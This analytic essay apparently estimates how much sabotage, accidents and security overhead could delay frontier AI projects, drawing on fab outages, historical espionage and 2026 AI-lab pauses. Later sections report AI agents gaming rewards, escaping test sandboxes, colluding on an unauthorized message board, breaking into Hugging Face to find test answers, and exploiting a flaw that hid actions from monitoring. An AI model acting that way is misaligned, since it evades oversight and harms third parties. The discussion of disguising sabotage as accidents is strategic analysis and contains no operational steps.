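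In the table, the costs of TSMC's four most recent accidents come from its annual reports covering 2018, 2019, 2024 and 2025. The dollar figures are approximate conversions, except for Samsung's, which come from DatacenterDynamics. The 2019 wafer figure is the range in TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019).

| Accident | Output lost or late | Cost to the company | Back to full output |
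|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, TSMC, 1999 | 1.5–2 weeks (forecast for Taiwan's fabs) | Not given | 90% on day 8 |
| Earthquake, TSMC, 2016 | 100,000 large and 20,000 smaller wafers, a quarter late | Not given | Deliveries 5–50 days late |
| Computer virus, TSMC, 2018 | 3% of a quarter's revenue | NT$2.6 billion ($85 million) | 3 days |
| Bad photoresist, TSMC, 2019 | 10,000–30,000 wafers | NT$3.4 billion ($110 million) | Made up in the next quarter |
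| Power cut, Samsung, 2021 | 71,000 wafers affected | $270–360 million | Over a month |
| Fire, Renesas, 2021 | Whole line for 29 days | ¥17 billion ($155 million) a month | 14 weeks |
| Contamination, Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022 | 7 exabytes (Western Digital only) | Not given | About a month |
| Earthquake, TSMC, 2024 | Some wafers | NT$3 billion ($93 million) | 3 days |
| Earthquakes, TSMC, 2025 | Up to 20,000 wafers (press reports) | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) | A few days |

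Early estimates of damage inside a plant were often too low, as at TSMC in 2016 and Samsung's Austin plant. Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected the Austin plant to be back in full operation "after at least one week". A government that sabotaged a fab would probably be no better than the owner at predicting how long the damage would last.

TSMC also closed the security gap that allowed the virus outbreak, and after the bad photoresist it tightened its checks on incoming materials and inspected wafers more often during production. These checks would catch some deliberate tampering, so a saboteur who copied an old accident would probably cause less disruption than the original did.

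### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers also depend on outside materials, and in 2026 they lost part of their helium supply for months. Fabs need helium, a byproduct of natural gas, to make advanced chips. Qatar supplied about 30 percent of the world's helium until Iranian attacks on its Ras Laffan gas complex halted production and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Helium spot prices more than doubled. In March, Fortune (2026) described Asian chipmakers as "on edge".

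The feared chip shortage did not happen. Ten weeks into the helium shortage, Hutcheson (2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production, in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*. TSMC recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, and the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the helium shortage to cost it only about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter. In late June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that production was still running normally.

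One reason they give is that chipmakers had long-term contracts with suppliers in different regions. Another is that underground storage held more helium than the industry uses in a year. Chip companies also use only about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid nearly everyone else for it. If a third of the supply disappeared, the rest would still be more than two and a half times what they need.

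This is good evidence that chipmakers can cope with a partial loss of an ordinary raw material. It is weaker evidence about specialized goods that only one company makes, because chipmakers can't switch to another supplier, and there are often no other users who could give up their share.

### From lost wafers to lost compute

An outage at a fab doesn't switch off chips already in data centers. A wafer spoiled on its first day of processing would have left the fab about three months later. Workers would then have packaged its chips, built them into servers and installed them in a data center.

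Epoch AI estimates a lag of one to two quarters between a chip's sale and its use. It based this on the gap at the end of 2025, when chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents but only 12 to 16 million were running. The lag may be shrinking. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks.

If chips come into use three to six months after their wafers are finished, spoiling a wafer at the start of production would reduce compute roughly six to nine months later, about as long as a seven-month lead. Spoiling one at the end would still not reduce compute for at least three months, so an attack on a fab would come too late to stop a project that was a few weeks from its goal. AI companies that heard about the attack would also have months to rent replacement compute.

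The size of the eventual shortfall depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. The stock tripled in 2025. More recent figures, from October 2026, cover the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will end up doubling every nine months too:

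stock after t months = starting stock × 2^(t/9)

One month's new chips then add 2^(1/9) − 1, or 8 percent, to the starting stock. If every fab in the world lost a month of AI chip output and never made it up, the stock a year after the gap reached the data centers would be smaller by 8 percent of its starting size. It would otherwise have grown to 2.52 times its starting size, so the shortfall is 0.08 ÷ 2.52, or 3.2 percent. The last column of the next table is for an accident that stops only one fab, assumed to make a quarter of the world's AI chips.

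| Months since the gap began | Every fab loses a month | One fab loses a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% less compute | 1.9% less compute |
| 6 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 24 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

If progress is proportional to compute, as in the estimate for a lost campus, these shortfalls add up to a delay of about 18 days over the first year when every fab stops, and about four and a half days when one does. Faster growth in the stock of chips hardly changes the shortfall after a year. If the stock triples every year, the shortfall is still 3.2 percent, because the lost month of production is larger but later chips also reduce its share of the stock sooner.

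An outage would cause a greater loss of computing power if it delayed a new generation of chips. The table does not capture this because it assumes that all chips are equally good. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Epoch AI also suggests that any recent slowdown in the growth of new capacity may be a lull between generations, with Nvidia only beginning to ship its Rubin chips.

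### Could a state block supply for months or years?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a much stronger claim about chip supply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later essay defending MAIM. They write that a powerful state could cut off the best AI hardware "for months or years" because the hardware's supply chains are so fragile. They offer no evidence or breakdown for the estimate. Their claim raises the questions of how long a cutoff would have to last to make a difference and whether any state could sustain one that long.

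The next table assumes a complete halt to new AI chips, when the stock would otherwise double every nine months. The last column shows the total lost progress, calculated as before.

| Length of halt | Less compute at the end | Progress lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | About 10 days |
| 6 months | 37% | 5 weeks |
| 12 months | 60% | 18 weeks |
| 24 months | 84% | 13 months |

Short halts in chip production do little to delay a project because most of the chips it would use next month are already installed. A halt would have to last about 16 months to erase a seven-month lead, or about 14 months if the leader's compute had been growing fourfold a year, OpenAI's recent pace. Chips already on their way to data centers would postpone the effect by another three to six months. These figures assume that the rival's chip supply continues.

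The leading project could hold out longer by taking a bigger share of the existing chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If no new chips arrived, it could in principle quadruple its compute by raising its share to 40 to 60 percent. Buying the extra compute from other users would be extremely expensive, and its competitors would be trying to do the same. A government that treated the race as an emergency might requisition the chips.

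No accident on record has halted production for anything close to 14 months. The longest recovery, at Renesas, took 14 weeks and involved a single production line, with shipments back to normal after about 18 weeks. TSMC has fabs at three main sites in Taiwan and another in Arizona, and the 2016 earthquake stopped only one of the Taiwanese sites. When one site is down, the company can prioritize its most valuable orders at the others, where the production process allows it. Smartphone chips brought in 38 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, while the company expected AI processors for servers to bring in a low-teens percentage that year. AI's share has grown since, which leaves less other work for AI orders to displace.

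Losing a whole supplier would be different, and how soon AI projects felt it would depend on what the supplier made.

Losing TSMC would stop production of most new AI processors. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but a customer has to redesign its chip for another company's process, which commonly takes a year or more. Buying from several chip designers offers little protection, because they may all depend on TSMC. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all three. Building a new fab takes years. In April 2024, TSMC had just put up the last steel beam of its second Arizona fab and planned to start production there in 2028. It would presumably have worked faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to finish within a year.

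Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones. If ASML stopped delivering them, existing machines would keep working as long as they had spare parts and maintenance, so the main effect at first would be slower growth in chip output. In January 2022, a fire at an ASML factory in Berlin damaged an area that made parts for its most advanced machines, and the company said it expected no significant effect on its output that year. The fire was small, so it is only weak evidence that production could withstand a larger disruption.

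Packaging joins the processor to its memory. A stoppage there would delay finished processors but not ruin them, since they could be stored. New packaging capacity is also cheaper than new fabs. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend about 10 percent of its investment budget on packaging, testing and mask making combined, compared with 70 to 80 percent on advanced manufacturing processes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. If one stopped production, the other two probably wouldn't have enough spare capacity to fill the gap.

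Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore probably right that destroying or cutting off a supplier like TSMC could block supply for years. But this would not be covert. If several sites were lost in the same period, companies and governments would investigate it as an attack, and everyone would see a naval blockade of Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention secrecy in their sentence, and one open measure has already worked without physical damage. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022.

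A saboteur could pass off only a much smaller outage as an accident. TSMC had five notable accidents between February 2016 and January 2025, or roughly one every two years, so another would not look strange. The bad photoresist of 2019 delayed about a week's worth of the company's revenue, and most of the other accidents caused shorter delays or soon ended. By the earlier estimate, even a disguised month-long stoppage at a fab making a quarter of the world's AI chips would delay AI by only a few days.

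### Damage to shared suppliers

A state that damaged a major chip supplier would also lose chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in April 2024 that almost all AI innovators were working with the company. American companies depend on TSMC most, so an American attack on its output would make little sense. China has less to lose in AI chips because American rules have pushed its designers toward Chinese fabs. But many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad, and China's electronics industry buys large numbers of Taiwanese chips for other products.

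If an outage stopped new chip supplies for everyone, a laggard with a quarter of the leader's chips would still have a quarter of them a year later. It would gain only if its own stock kept growing. If that stock doubled every nine months while the leader's stayed the same, the laggard would need 18 months to catch up, which is longer than the halt that would use up a seven-month lead. Chinese fabs might keep producing during a halt at TSMC, but they make fewer and less advanced chips, so their output would probably not grow that fast.

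The helium shortage is an example of damage that spread to bystanders. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* warned during the crisis that Chinese chipmakers would face soaring costs and a shortage "alongside all other buyers". It predicted that suppliers would be pressed to supply medical scanners, defense customers and the largest national chipmakers before smaller fabs. The richest AI companies and their suppliers would be among the last to run short of a material like helium, so the attacker's own weaker firms might suffer first.

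A state without an AI project would lose the least, because it has no AI training of its own to delay. But it would still need chips for cars, phones and weapons, and it would risk retaliation from every country that lost supplies, including friendly ones.

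## Delay through mistrust and security measures

Mistrust can slow an AI project even when all its chips work, because staff spend time checking equipment, suppliers and one another. The net-delay formula includes this slowdown as the security overhead, O. In the example of a six-week stoppage, an assumed overhead of 5 percent produced about two-thirds of the delay. Nobody has measured the overhead at a sabotaged AI project, but suspicion has slowed older organizations, and in 2026 two AI companies stopped parts of their training to tighten security.

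### From an unexplained fault to lasting rules

Mistrust usually begins with a fault that nobody can explain. Engineers look for ordinary causes, such as a worn part or a software bug, and if they find none they start to doubt the instruments, the suppliers or each other. Managers then open an investigation, which takes skilled people away from their work and often shuts down the equipment being examined. Afterward the organization keeps some of the precautions it introduced, such as restricting access or requiring a second signature for every change. These can last for years, partly because whoever lifts a precaution takes the blame if something goes wrong later.

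Mistrust and security measures can delay a project even without a real attack. Sabotage is rare compared with ordinary faults, so most alarms are false even when the investigators are good. Suppose that one in 1,000 unexplained faults is deliberate, and that a warning sign, such as an odd login, accompanies 90 percent of deliberate faults and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 faults, 90 acts of sabotage and 4,995 accidents would show the sign. Fewer than 2 percent of the warnings would be real, but the investigators would have to spend time on all of them.

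A company can't treat every fault as suspicious. At ByteDance's rate of silent chip errors, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. If each led to a one-day security stoppage, a training run would lose about 11 percent of its time, and a run on 100,000 GPUs would be idle more than half the time.

How much a false alarm delays a project depends on how much work stops with it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the company's own AI agents. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm that they cannot rule out in time therefore stops as much work as a real one, at least at first. Anthropic's *Improving our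 alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for test environments that blocks the suspicious action, ends that one task and alerts a person, so a false alarm stops only a single task.

### Suspicion at Natanz

In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times quoted a participant in the Stuxnet operation who said the centrifuge failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid. The worm hid the damage behind normal readings, so the operators had no reason to suspect the control system. Digital Trends reports that the scientists began to second-guess themselves and that Iranian security agents investigated the failures.

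Sanger's sources said that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down the whole cascade of 164 to look for sabotage. If five had failed, the shutdown took about 33 times as much capacity out of use as the failures did. Such shutdowns might explain some of the cascades that inspectors found spinning without uranium in 2009. The Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. They also dismissed staff, though Sanger's sources gave no number.

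The suspicion spread beyond the plant. In October 2010 Iran's intelligence minister announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies". The same month, the head of the atomic energy organization said that some employees had passed secrets to the West and that the organization had since restricted access to information.

This is better evidence of what the attackers intended than of what they achieved. The officials who spoke to Sanger had reason to present the operation as clever, and nobody outside Iran knows how long the investigations took or whom they kept from working. Monthly output of enriched uranium rose during the period, so suspicion did not stop the plant. It may have slowed the installation of new machines, but that would have taken some time to affect output.

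### Organizations that slowed themselves

The CIA's search for a Soviet spy in its own ranks lasted much longer and was not prompted by sabotage. KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in December 1961 and told the Americans that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA. The agency's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, believed him. Golitsyn also warned that later defectors would be fakes, and when another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA locked him up for about three years.

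Investigators considered dozens of CIA officers as suspects and found no spy. Several of the officers lost promotions or their jobs, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that let the agency compensate people whose careers the hunt had damaged. The division responsible for the Soviet Union suffered most, because officers who suspected every Soviet volunteer of being a plant had little reason to recruit any. William Colby, the director who forced Angleton out in December 1974, said he could not find that Angleton's staff had ever caught a spy.

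Angleton's hunt slowed one part of the CIA for roughly a decade, far longer than any delay that physical damage caused at Natanz or Vemork. But intelligence work depends more on trusting sources than engineering does, and Angleton held his post for 20 years. A company whose managers answer to investors would probably end such a hunt sooner. Ending a hunt can also leave an organization reluctant to look for real spies. Many CIA officers remembered the episode with distaste, which may be one reason the agency was slow to look inside its own ranks after it began losing Soviet agents in 1985. Aldrich Ames, who had betrayed most of them, was not arrested until 1994.

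In January 1944, the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, produced the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for sympathizers in German-occupied Europe, including advice on slowing organizations from within. *How World War II Bureaucratic Sabotage Endures in the Defense Department* describes the manual's advice for office workers, which includes insisting on official channels, referring everything to large committees, arguing over wording, demanding written orders and applying every rule to the letter. These tactics look like diligence, and they resemble the measures an organization adopts after a security scare.

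No good record exists of how much the manual's readers delayed the Germans, so the manual is evidence only of what American officers expected to work. According to the essay, many offices now behave this way unprompted. It cites figures that employees spend at least 31 hours a month in unproductive meetings, about 18 percent of working time at 40 hours a week. Surveys of people who dislike meetings probably overstate the loss. Still, an organization that already tolerates such losses would hardly notice one more obstructive colleague, and that colleague could add little to them.

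### The Manhattan Project's secrecy

The American atomic bomb project is the strongest counterexample. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested a bomb just under three years later, in July 1945, under some of the strictest secrecy ever imposed on a scientific project. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and few of them knew what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required.

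The secrecy did slow the work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. He also found that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know that storing too much of the material together could start a chain reaction. These are Feynman's own recollections, but Leo Szilard, one of the project's founders, also complained that restricting what each group knew delayed the work.

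Three things limited the delay. Groves imposed the rules at the start, so nobody had to change their working habits midway. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won an exception that let scientists there discuss almost everything with one another. Groves also sometimes overruled security officers to keep people the project needed. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, whose left-wing associations had alarmed the Army's security officers. Project officials sometimes suspected sabotage when equipment failed, but they never confirmed a case instigated by the enemy, and investigating these failures did not halt the work.

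The Manhattan Project had money to pursue several routes to the bomb at once, so a slow group did not necessarily hold up the rest. The example shows that a fast project can succeed under heavy security, but not that security causes little delay, because no one can say how much faster the project would have gone with looser rules. The rules also failed to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, which had at least four spies at Los Alamos.

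### What stronger protection asks of an AI company

The usual scale for AI security comes from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale to research ideas, meaning the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. The table lists some of the measures it adds.

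| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of key computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Sharing only with teams that need to know | Minimal |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices, spot checks on staff | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, two-person access, travel rules, no remotely hosted AI coding assistants | Reshapes the organization |
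| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | No remote work, government-style clearance, housing on site | Reshapes the organization |

Ideas are harder to protect than weights because people remember and discuss them, so protecting them restricts daily work more. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the rules at this level allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

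They give no figure for the slowdown. The experts they consulted agreed that the top security levels would be costly but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. One of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research. Most of the others came from security, so the panel knew more about the protections than about the research those protections would interrupt.

A company that fears sabotage rather than theft could choose a less burdensome set of security measures. Radio shielding and masked windows help prevent leaks but do little to stop someone from corrupting a training run. Two-person access and checks on suppliers help against both theft and sabotage. Strict compartments may even help a saboteur, since fewer people can see enough of the project to notice that something is wrong.

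The ban on remotely hosted coding assistants could slow the project more than most of the other rules. In OpenAI's survey, researchers valued three months' use of their best coding agents at 40 percent of their team's headcount. A company that builds its own models could avoid most of that loss by running the assistants inside the isolated network, though it would need the chips there to run them.

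The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts most leading companies at about security level 3 in 2026. It describes a reported breach that April, in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND thought the measures needed for level 5, the highest, could take five years. *Security* (2025), a talk by one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, gives a goal of making level 5 available to American laboratories within three years. The group now has over 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard intended to be "productivity-optimised", but how far it succeeds won't be known until a company works under it.

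### Vetting and isolated networks

Vetting would seriously disrupt American AI companies because so many of their researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that about 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The estimate covers universities as well as companies.

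The US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and in 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months, longer than the current seven-month American lead. If a rule kept 30 percent of a project's researchers away from its most sensitive work and halved their contribution, the project would slow by 15 percent, or nearly eight weeks over a year. These inputs are assumptions, but the resulting delay is longer than most deniable losses of compute would cause.

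Suspicion can also drive people away permanently. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950. The authorities kept him in the country under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China, where he led its missile program. Birthplace is a poor guide to loyalty. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, three were born in the United States. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien until October 1942.

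Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, interviewed industry and government leaders whose priorities include vetting suited to AI work and public funding for protections that companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments. But the case for public funding is plausible, since a company pays the whole cost of its security while its country shares the benefit.

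Isolated networks raise a similar problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) ("OpenAI will train its advanced models without internet access") reports former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's argument that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer was also cautious because training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments involved.

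In October 2026 OpenAI announced a narrower form of isolation. It barred its models from the live internet during training and gave them a stored, indexed copy of web material instead. Its researchers did not have to move. This suggests that a company can protect the most dangerous part of its work with much less disruption than Adler's version would cause.

### The pauses of 2026

The closest thing to a measurement of O comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026. Most of it involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which models practice in simulated settings called environments.

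| When | Company | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Progress on one RL run, which it rolled back | 3 days | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Flawed environments |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Normal work of about 150 product engineers | Two to three months | Growing exposure to attackers |
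| July–August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | Its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, and a new model's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Its agents' unauthorized access to real systems |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |

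None of these stopped a whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the summer pause, though OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August. If half of OpenAI's progress depended on the work it stopped, the two-week pause delayed it by one week. The September pause stopped more of the work. If 80 percent of progress depended on what stopped, the 11-day pause delayed OpenAI by about 1.3 weeks.

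The lasting measures probably cause more delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference (the computing a model uses to produce output) that it monitors. If a quarter of the company's research compute goes to monitored inference, monitoring raises the compute needed for the same research by 5 percent, so a fixed amount of compute supports 4.8 percent less research (1 ÷ 1.05 = 0.952). If progress is proportional to compute, that is a delay of about 2.5 weeks over a year. If the monitored share is half, the loss is 9 percent, or 4.7 weeks. The assumed overhead of 5 percent looks realistic, and may be low once engineers' time is included. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

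METR estimates, however, that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, a period that includes the April freeze and the months when engineers moved to security. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining and RL for a time. Anthropic might have sped up even more without these measures, but the overhead was too small to prevent a large acceleration. Most of the people who moved were product engineers, whose absence delayed new features more than new models. Some of the work may have made up for the time it took, because during the freeze Anthropic found problems in over 10 percent of its environments, and a model learns less from a broken task.

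OpenAI resumed training on October 1 (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, October 23, 2026). Its ban on internet access has no end date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by the end of August, while some high-risk environments still awaited review. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other issues emerge.

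### What carries over to sabotage

Nearly all these stoppages followed misconduct by the companies' own AI agents. The exception is the 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved in early April, months before it disclosed any incident. It moved them partly because it thought Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. This is the closest case to a stoppage caused by fear of state action, keeping those engineers occupied for two to three months.

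The general pattern should hold for sabotage. A company would stop the affected work, continue the rest, restart within weeks and keep some of the new rules. But a hidden saboteur is much harder to investigate than misbehaving agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did and could have copies of the same models attack the defenses again. Investigators would have fewer records of a human spy's actions and no copy of the spy to test. The investigation might therefore have no clear end, and employees would be among the suspects. The CIA's hunt went on for a decade for these reasons.

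In Condon's account, lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing the companies to slow down and build guardrails, which gave them an incentive to stop that a victim of sabotage might lack. A company that suspected a rival state of trying to slow it would have the opposite incentive, since a long pause would give the rival what it wanted. It might accept more risk and carry on, as Groves did with Oppenheimer.

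So a saboteur has less control over O than over physical damage, because the target chooses how to react. A calm company would add rules only while they prevented more loss than they caused. Iran's managers were not calm, and reportedly shut down whole cascades over a few broken machines. A government that took over a national AI project after a scare might also overreact. But a company weeks from a decisive advance has the strongest reason to put off new rules, and the overhead would have little time to add up. Mistrust is therefore most likely to delay a project that is still a year or more from its goal.

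### Security adopted early

Security can also reduce delay by making later attacks harder. In the formula for repeated attacks, it lowers k, the fraction of the previous attack's effect that each new one achieves. Several changes Anthropic made in the spring would hamper a saboteur as much as a thief, including fewer accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, so human intruders can't use them either.

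The fixes are hard to check from outside. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

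Whether early protection saves time overall depends on how likely a scare is. Suppose that modest measures, adopted two years ahead, slow a company by 2 percent, or about 2.1 weeks. A company that waits and then has a scare loses 4.6 weeks, two to a full stop and 2.6 to hurried restrictions over the next year. On those assumed figures, early adoption saves time if the chance of a scare is above about 45 percent. That threshold is lower if the measures also prevent a theft or an attack, and higher if hurried rules slow work as little as Anthropic's experience suggests.

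The calculation favors the lower security levels, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden. They make no such claim for levels 4 and 5, but they advise companies that might need those levels to begin the slow parts now, such as secure buildings, screening programs and checks on hardware suppliers. Planning takes few resources and keeps the option open. A company that waited to request cleared staff and isolated buildings until it found a foreign state in its network would need months to get the staff and years to get the buildings, so during the current race it would have to rely on the protection it already had.

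## How AI-driven attack and defense change the odds

People planned and ran every operation in the historical record, often after months or years of preparation. AI agents can now do part of that work, so the record may understate what a saboteur could achieve. Agents might prepare an attack faster and let one sponsor run many attacks at once. The target can also use agents to search for flaws, trace an intruder and rewrite software.

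Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, said in Senate testimony in March 2025 that attackers could gain a sudden advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned of a possible future AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's defenses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike". Testers have since measured how far real systems have come.

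### What testers have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of exercise that it completes 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

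The exercises have become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest, which each take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. If the horizon is now about 12 hours, the length of the longest exercise, it would have to double 7.4 more times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take about three years at the faster rate and five at the slower, or less if the real horizon is already much longer, as it could be. Stuxnet took a team several years to prepare, so on these trends agents would take over parts of such a project well before they could do all of it.

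AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. The first test is a 32-step attack, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of 10 attempts. It also beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in three of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of 10.

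Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. More importantly, the networks were small and undefended, and the models started inside them. The results are good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack once it has access, but they provide little evidence about whether it can get in and stay unnoticed.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own model. In August it wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, the top level in its safety rules, having rated earlier OpenAI models no higher than High. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

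- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra had a perfect score on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data and built another test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws. Astra did much better on that test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less computing. In tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

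The developer ran these tests on its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict access. A bigger limitation is that the threshold covers only breaking in. A covert saboteur of an AI project would also have to understand the training well enough to do damage that looks like bad luck, and keep it up for weeks. Neither AISI nor OpenAI reported testing this.

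### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the agents escaped their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, to look for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

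| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| July 13 | Last action that Hugging Face recorded | 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate its own agents | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |

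When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that the attack had come from its own test.

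A state would not make that phone call, so a victim would probably need more than nine days to identify a silent sponsor. The agents were also not trying to protect a sponsor. Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and a careful operator would leave less evidence behind.

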